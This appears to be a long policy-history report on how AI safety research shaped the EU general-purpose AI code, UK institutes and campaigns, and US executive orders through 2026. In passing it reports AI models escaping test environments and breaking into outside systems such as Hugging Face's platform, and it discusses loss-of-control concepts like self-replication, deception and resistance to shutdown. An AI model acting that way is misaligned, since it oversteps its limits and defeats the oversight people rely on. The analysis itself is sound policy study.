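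The definition of loss of control also became more detailed. Recital 110 mentions "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and lists models that copy themselves as a separate risk. The second draft listed evading oversight and a tendency to "deceive" as examples. The final text defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It includes self-replication, resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes.

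The last two causes come from the middle of the argument that Bostrom made and Carlsmith developed, which is the part Thorstad considers weakest. Few people outside AI safety research would describe software as power-seeking, and the second draft still put the term in quotation marks. These causes are the clearest trace of the researchers' ideas in EU rules, given their wording, the changes between drafts and the fact that Bengio and Anderljung were among the drafters.

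### Who decides how much risk is too much

A signatory must write a frontier safety framework, which the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. For each risk, it then describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with risk levels set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding. It must also send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market.

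The second draft called for those levels to be set, where possible, on a fixed scale that would allow comparison between companies. Under the final text, each company defines its own "appropriate" levels and justifies them. Developers therefore answer the question that Article 55 left open, although they must now explain their reasons to a regulator.

The code brought back independent testers, whom the negotiators had left out of Article 55. Qualified outsiders must evaluate a signatory's model, in addition to the company's own staff. A company is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it looks for evaluators early and cannot find any.

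The meaning of some commitments remained unclear even after the code was published. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, which requires companies to say who is responsible for managing risk. The study separates responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and offers companies a detailed checklist.

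### Two studies for the drafters

Researchers also tried to inform the code from outside. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, led two studies with the code in mind.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, mass-casualty weapons, and discrimination. The team came from KU Leuven, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stanford and the institute. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent of the experts agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would help. The figures were 70 to 86 per cent for pre-release risk assessments and 62 to 87 per cent for pre-release outside audits. Between 51 and 78 per cent supported limits set by a third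 party, which the code does not impose.

Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. The survey also assumed that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would supervise them. The results are therefore weak evidence about a voluntary code with a small supervisor.

The other study, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), reviewed 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in academic databases. It identified 13 categories of systemic risk, including control, warfare, discrimination, the environment and harms to non-humans, and 50 sources of risk. It recorded the risks and sources discussed in the literature without judging whether they were plausible. The researchers' affiliations included the institute, KU Leuven, Google Research, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, MIT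 and Utrecht.

Little evidence suggests that the drafters used either study. The survey carries the same date as the first draft and the review is dated eight days later, so the published versions cannot have shaped the original six risks. Neither study is credited in the code's commitments or risk list. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the survey and was a vice-chair of the code, but according to a footnote the two roles were unrelated. The code's requirements for incident reports and outside evaluation are a possible link, but Anderljung and others had proposed similar measures in 2023. A more unusual match is the term "non-human welfare", which appears in the second draft, a month after the review, and may have come from the review or from any of several hundred submissions. The code and the review differ on the main question of what counts as a systemic risk. The review treats discrimination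 and fundamental rights as systemic risks alongside loss of control, and the code does not.

### Signatures and enforcement

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No Chinese developer signed.

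Almost nobody liked the code's copyright rules. Publishers and other rightsholders said in a joint statement that the code did not protect their work. *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, had already criticised the drafters for not wanting transparency about copyright. xAI, at least, found rules about catastrophe easier to accept than rules about training data. The large developers' existing frameworks already included much of what the rules about catastrophe required, so their signatures are weak evidence that the drafters persuaded them of anything.

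For a year the Commission could not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers apply even to companies that did not sign the code.

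The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended. The Office has not followed their advice to have 100 people in its AI safety unit. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

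The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The changes Gao lists are delays to the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 or August 2028, and new bans on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Enforcement against model developers began on the original date.

In July 2026, just before that date, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform. Sixteen months earlier, Hugging Face had compared loss of control to science fiction. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The break-in was far from a permanent loss of human control, but it makes it hard to argue that milder forms of the risk are implausible.

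### A protein model outside the definition

The code's first specified risk covers biological weapons, but a model designed for biology may fall outside the rules. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

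They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These ratings are subjective and not based on experiments, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the danger. If the ratings are right, a duty to assess the risk would be useful.

However, the code's safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins rather than language. The Act itself is less clear. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider.

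Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 passes the compute test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. This looks like a mistake. They give 771 billion tokens of training data, so the usual formula yields, for one pass through the data,

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21.

The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, after two or three passes. The downloadable version, which worries them most, therefore probably fails both tests.

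They suggest that the Commission drop or widen the language test, which it could do alone because the guidelines are not binding. That might cover the largest ESM3 model but probably not the smallest, unless the Commission also relaxed the compute test. The Commission could instead designate ESM3 individually under a broader reading of "general-purpose". Legislators could also amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk, or add biological models to the EU's export controls.

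The gap is older than the code, since Anderljung and colleagues had already left narrow systems to other laws in 2023.

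## The United Kingdom: a summit and an institute, but no law

British ministers took up the warnings about advanced AI sooner than EU legislators did, but at the end of 2026 Britain still had no statute on frontier AI. It had an institute that tests models with their developers' permission, and it had started an international scientific report.

### The road to Downing Street

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a meeting Sunak held at 10 Downing Street with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". The government's note of the 24 May meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed,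 six days before the extinction statement came out. Sunak had therefore talked about the idea with the companies before most people read it, and by October he was quoting the statement in a speech.

This account is slightly too simple. Sunak has since advised Anthropic and Microsoft. The government had also announced a £100 million taskforce in April, a month before the meeting, partly to help Britain build and adopt AI models. The meeting may have turned the taskforce towards safety, but so may the people involved. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised Sunak on AI and helped set up the taskforce. Ian Hogarth, another investor, became its chair in June, two months after he called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in a newspaper essay.

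Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on Shevlane and colleagues' paper about testing for dangerous capabilities, were among the advisers to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce began to run tests of that kind. Jade Leung, who co-wrote both policy papers of 2023, later became the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Labour's prime minister from 2024. Some of the experts had thus become officials themselves. This is good evidence of a channel from research to policy, but it raises the same difficulty as Haas's ozone study, where the community that influenced policy included people who made it.

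### Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The words "deliberate" and "unintentional" correspond to the arguments about misuse and loss of control. The same passage contains the phrase about "alignment with human intent" that reappeared in the EU's Recital 110. The signatories did not mention extinction or explain why a model might escape control, and they took on no binding duties.

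Sunak had said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Both researchers who wanted better tests and a government that wanted investment could accept that reasoning. The government needed money and cooperative companies to set up an institute, but it did not need a vote in Parliament. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their most powerful models before release, and Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The only proposals from Anderljung and colleagues that Britain adopted were some of the ways for officials to see what developers were doing, and these were voluntary.

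### The bill that Labour promised

Labour went into the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had also promised to give the institute a basis in law. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models but announced no bill to impose them.

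The delay has several plausible explanations. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the new Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Kyle's department was meanwhile presenting AI as a source of economic growth. The department also renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, which put the emphasis on crime and national security.

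Industry also had far more access to ministers than campaigners did. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. The count comes from supporters of a campaign for regulation, who acknowledge that such meetings are part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence.

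The institute may have made a law seem less urgent. When an MP called for enforceable standards, a minister cited existing rules on how people use AI and then the institute's work, according to Westminster Brief. The NIH guidelines probably had the same effect on Congress in the 1970s, but the institute, unlike the NIH, has no grants to withhold. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

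The lack of a law in 2023 is only weak evidence against Kingdon's theory, since nobody in government was trying to use the policy window to pass one. The lack of a law after 2024 is harder to explain with the theory, because a party with a large majority had promised one in its manifesto and campaigners had a draft ready.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also backed a review of the science, chaired by Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The British institute provides the secretariat. The report reviews evidence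 and makes no policy recommendations.

People often compare the International AI Safety Report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Both summarise published research, and neither tells governments what to do. But governments elect the IPCC's leadership and approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This process takes years and can blunt the wording, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown. Bengio's team can publish every year without anyone's approval, so governments can ignore its report more easily. In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI whose legal standing is closer to the IPCC's.

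The subject is also less settled. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The experts broadly agreed that the models of the time could not cause it. Connor Leahy, an AI executive who campaigns against superintelligence, complained that an October 2025 update left out existential risk. The report also used "systemic risk" differently from the EU. It applied the term to effects on jobs, markets and the environment, and put biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

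Official documents cite the report more often than laws do. Ministers acknowledged the interim version at the next summit, in Seoul. EU negotiators had settled the AI Act before the report existed. In California, an expert group appointed by the governor cited the 2025 edition, and legislators then mentioned the group's work in a statute. The report's link to that statute is indirect, and the experts had many other sources.

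### Briefing Parliament one member at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at almost everything), briefed more than 70 ordinary parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. One of its policy advisers, leticiagarcia (2025), described the briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Roughly a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, a third were peers and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many agreed to meet after an unsolicited email and several reminders. Between 80 and 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots.

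The adviser began the briefings with the 2023 extinction statement and the scientists and company heads who had signed it, because a campaigner who only asserts that AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot. Some lawmakers assumed that if a system misbehaved, an engineer must have programmed it to. The adviser explained that developers grow models through training rather than writing their behaviour line by line. One in three of the lawmakers signed ControlAI's own statement.

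By 5 May 2026 ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster, according to lgonza. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate would yield only about 78 signatures from 160 meetings, so unless there were many more meetings, over 40 people signed without a briefing or before they had one. The length of the campaign is also uncertain. lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, while ControlAI dates its briefings from November in one account and September in another. A September start lowers the average from about eight signatures a month to six.

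The signatures are also weaker evidence of belief than they look. lgonza describes the statement as "recognising AI extinction risk". Its text, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, has three parts:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that the risk of extinction should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".
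- Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

The first part reports what other people said, and the last asks the government to honour a manifesto, so a member could sign in good faith while thinking extinction very unlikely. The people who agreed to a briefing were probably more receptive than those who ignored the email, and no comparison group heard a milder message. The totals also don't show that anyone changed a minister's mind.

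ControlAI's demands grew as its list of signatories did. In 2025 it wanted a regulator that would license the training of models above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre at that limit would need about three years to train such a model. By February 2026 ControlAI was concentrating on a prohibition, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. People who signed in 2025 had not endorsed a prohibition.

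The campaign also produced legislative text. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of the signatories, drafted an amendment to the government's cyber security bill with help from ControlAI, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. A minister would also have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. The amendment's origin is unusually easy to trace because supporters of the campaign name both the drafter and the group that helped.

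### Extinction, or jobs and children

Others who worry about the same danger think talk of extinction puts people off. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and existential risk came last. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience.

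A forced choice of this kind ranks messages but cannot show that the last one fails to persuade. It also relies on respondents' own predictions of what would move them to act. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, which weakens the case for the winning theme. In a randomised trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults, extinction also came last for willingness to act, but environmental harm came first and jobs did only moderately well.

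The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain, in June 2025. Sixty per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Some campaigners also say Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues write that polls show it holding steady at around 60 per cent. The June survey could not show a two-year fall without an earlier poll to compare it with, and differences in wording could explain much of the gap.

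ControlAI replies that more than 100 lawmakers signed its statement, although staff and MPs had warned at the start that nobody would sign one containing the word "extinction". Its advisers also argue that campaigners lose trust if they tell different audiences different things. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States offer them some support, since stories about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms.

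The evidence on one side comes from lawmakers, who can ask questions during a 45-minute meeting with an adviser, and on the other from survey respondents, who see one line of text. Nobody has tested the two messages against each other on lawmakers. ControlAI uses extinction to get attention and refuses to soften that warning, but even it has had to describe smaller harms in its drafting. Its statement turns to national security, and its amendment to power cuts and deaths.

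### The autumn of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, during a summer in which AI agents repeatedly exceeded their instructions. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported incidents. He added in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

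The next day Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Burnham to support it. The government refused but said it was "exploring" narrower action, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

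On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) cites discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of challenging automated decisions. The committee wants a single regulator, bans on some uses and prior approval for high-risk systems. Its case for a law does not mention extinction, although four of its twelve members, including Sobel, had signed ControlAI's statement. Still, a regulator with power over models before release would serve both of the causes Sobel was promoting, protecting human rights and preventing extinction.

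The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to the researchers' proposals. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in British protection, including compulsory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop deployment. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed most of these in a 2023 paper, but the EU had adopted several of them by 2026, so the committee may not have taken them from that paper.

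Ministers could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was nearing a point where AI might improve itself without human direction. He read from a letter the institute had sent the day before, in which it warned that companies "are now using AI to build their next models", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is an unusual public record of technical experts advising a head of government.

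Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said Burnham had picked up many of the committee's principles. The committee had reported only 12 days earlier, and it too called for incident reports and independent checks. But Byrne has an interest in claiming that influence, and the proposal leaves out the legal powers the committee recommended.

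Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, and the only bill in the announcement was the one on cyber security. One argument for that order is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and a British law could not control how they train them. But it could set conditions for selling those models in Britain, as the EU does in its own market, and a G20 agreement would need the support of both the American and Chinese governments. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend and planned to call Altman. Sunak had met the same three people in 2023, and the institute still had no legal right to see their companies' models.

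## The White House: executive orders and a voluntary accord, 2023 to 2026

Britain's government set up its institute without legislation, and American presidents also bypassed the legislature by using executive orders. An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing statute gives the president power over them, and the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden used one in October 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, and Donald Trump cancelled it when he returned to office. In 2026, after AI models had broken into outside computer systems, Trump brought back several of the same ideas as voluntary promises.

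### The duty to report

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 covered discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI, and only a small part of it dealt with catastrophe. In Section 4.2 of the text, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The company had to disclose:

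- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how the company guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Biden's drafters defined these models partly by size and partly by what they could do. A model had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed a similarly pessimistic rule of thumb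 that May.

Few agreed tests for such abilities existed, so the drafters added numbers that would apply until Commerce set its own. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report those capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need

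10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about twelve days, to train a model that reached the main threshold. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so several weeks is more realistic. GPT-4 was under the threshold, so at first the duty mattered mostly for models that companies were still planning.

The biological threshold closed a gap in the EU's rules, which may not cover the protein model ESM3. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, so its developer would probably have had to report it. Anderljung and colleagues had not covered narrow systems, so the drafters probably got the idea for the threshold from someone else.

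Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress had passed so that industry could supply the armed forces. The order's drafters justified the new reporting duty as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", but the connection between defence supplies and a test for self-replication is loose. The Act let Biden move quickly, but he used it only to demand information, so a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway.

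### How the researchers' words got in

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues had listed things that future models might do, including letting a non-expert "design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Biden's definition uses similar wording, referring to non-experts who "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons and to "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

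Two drafters are unlikely to have come up with that last phrase independently, and the 10^26 threshold also matches the paper's example. Together, these matches are strong evidence that the drafters used the paper or a document derived from it. But they dropped persuasive disinformation, which was also on the paper's list, and added radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which stopped developers from escaping the threshold by using a different kind of arithmetic. They also left out any explanation of why a model might deceive people.

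AI companies provided another route. On 21 July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers. Their list began with weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use and self-replication, followed by societal risks such as bias. Until official guidance on testing was ready, Biden's order required companies to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, tool use and self-replication. These matched the first four subjects on the companies' list, in the same sequence, but left out bias. For those seven companies, the order mostly turned a promise into a duty to report, which they could hardly oppose. Some of their staff had also helped write that year's research papers, so the ideas may have reached the White House through the companies.

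People moved between research and government too. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), oversaw policy on technology and national security in Biden's White House, and then became head of RAND, a large think tank. Jeff Alstott worked with Matheny in the White House and also went to RAND. The Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023 and said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had received it.

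In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's order, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. People may exaggerate their work when they describe it to colleagues, but the account fits the careers of Matheny and Alstott. Both men, RAND's leading voices on AI, also recommended licensing, which the order does not include.

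### Fellows with an outside paymaster

Bordelon's investigation, published on 13 October 2023, was mainly about Congress. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely fund, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before with a grant of nearly $3 million. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such fellows.

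Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was drawing up a licensing plan, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two congressional committees. Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks, giving RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 and CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

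Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had such an interest, and ties to companies that new rules would affect. It had given OpenAI a large grant, one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried more about the effect on policy. She expected that the focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies.

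Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not select for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from that group. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the group had played no active role in screening or placing fellows and that suspicions of a financial motive were "misguided". He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

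An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 partly undercuts the reply about selection. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but it also promised to value ideological diversity. In *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2023) overstated Bordelon's findings by summarising them as covert influence. Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, though their funding was harder to see.

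The investigation is good evidence that the fellows had access to Congress. At least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. It is much weaker evidence that they influenced the wording of any policy, because Bordelon did not identify a clause that a fellow had written. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science. People close to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it. The article appeared 17 days before Biden signed the order, so it cannot show what any of these people contributed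 to the order.

Supporters and critics of the network both told Bordelon that Washington had too few staff who understood the technology. Without the fellows, senators might have had more independent advice or depended more on company lobbyists.

### Repeal and a voluntary replacement

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and ended the reporting duty. Paul Sabatier's theory predicts this kind of reversal after a change of government.

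Sixteen months later the White House had its own plan for examining frontier models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump privately signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

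Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order states that the section containing these provisions does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

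Trump's approach is voluntary, and it also uses a different kind of threshold from Biden's. Biden's drafters had fallen back on training compute, while Trump's chose a capability test, as Google had urged the EU to do in 2023. A capability test should track danger better than compute does, but this one is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold is. It also covers only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological weapons and the evasion of human control, which were both in Biden's definition.

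The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the two orders set some similar tasks, but that the emphasis has moved from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company deciding whether to volunteer therefore had reason to think the government might step in anyway.

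### A hoax and an accord

On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a Hoax" in a social media post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026).

Fifteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, and September had brought resignations and public warnings. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

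- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

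The idea of outside scrutiny is in the 2023 research papers, but the accord's structure may have come from financial accounting, where public companies have long had internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to examine the models' risks, which is a broader job than checking whether a company follows its own controls. The EU's code of practice also requires outside evaluation, so the accord added less for the companies that had signed the code's safety chapter than for Meta, which had not.

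The clause on hacking is easier to explain because it describes what had just happened. The break-ins created a problem for which solutions had been proposed years earlier, which fits John Kingdon's account well. Peter Haas's theory fits badly, because Trump accepted tests and audits two weeks after publicly rejecting the fear behind some of them.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bostrom had used the word for machines far more capable than people, but in the accord it means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* to readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The researchers' most famous term will therefore now appear in many official documents where it is not evidence of their influence.

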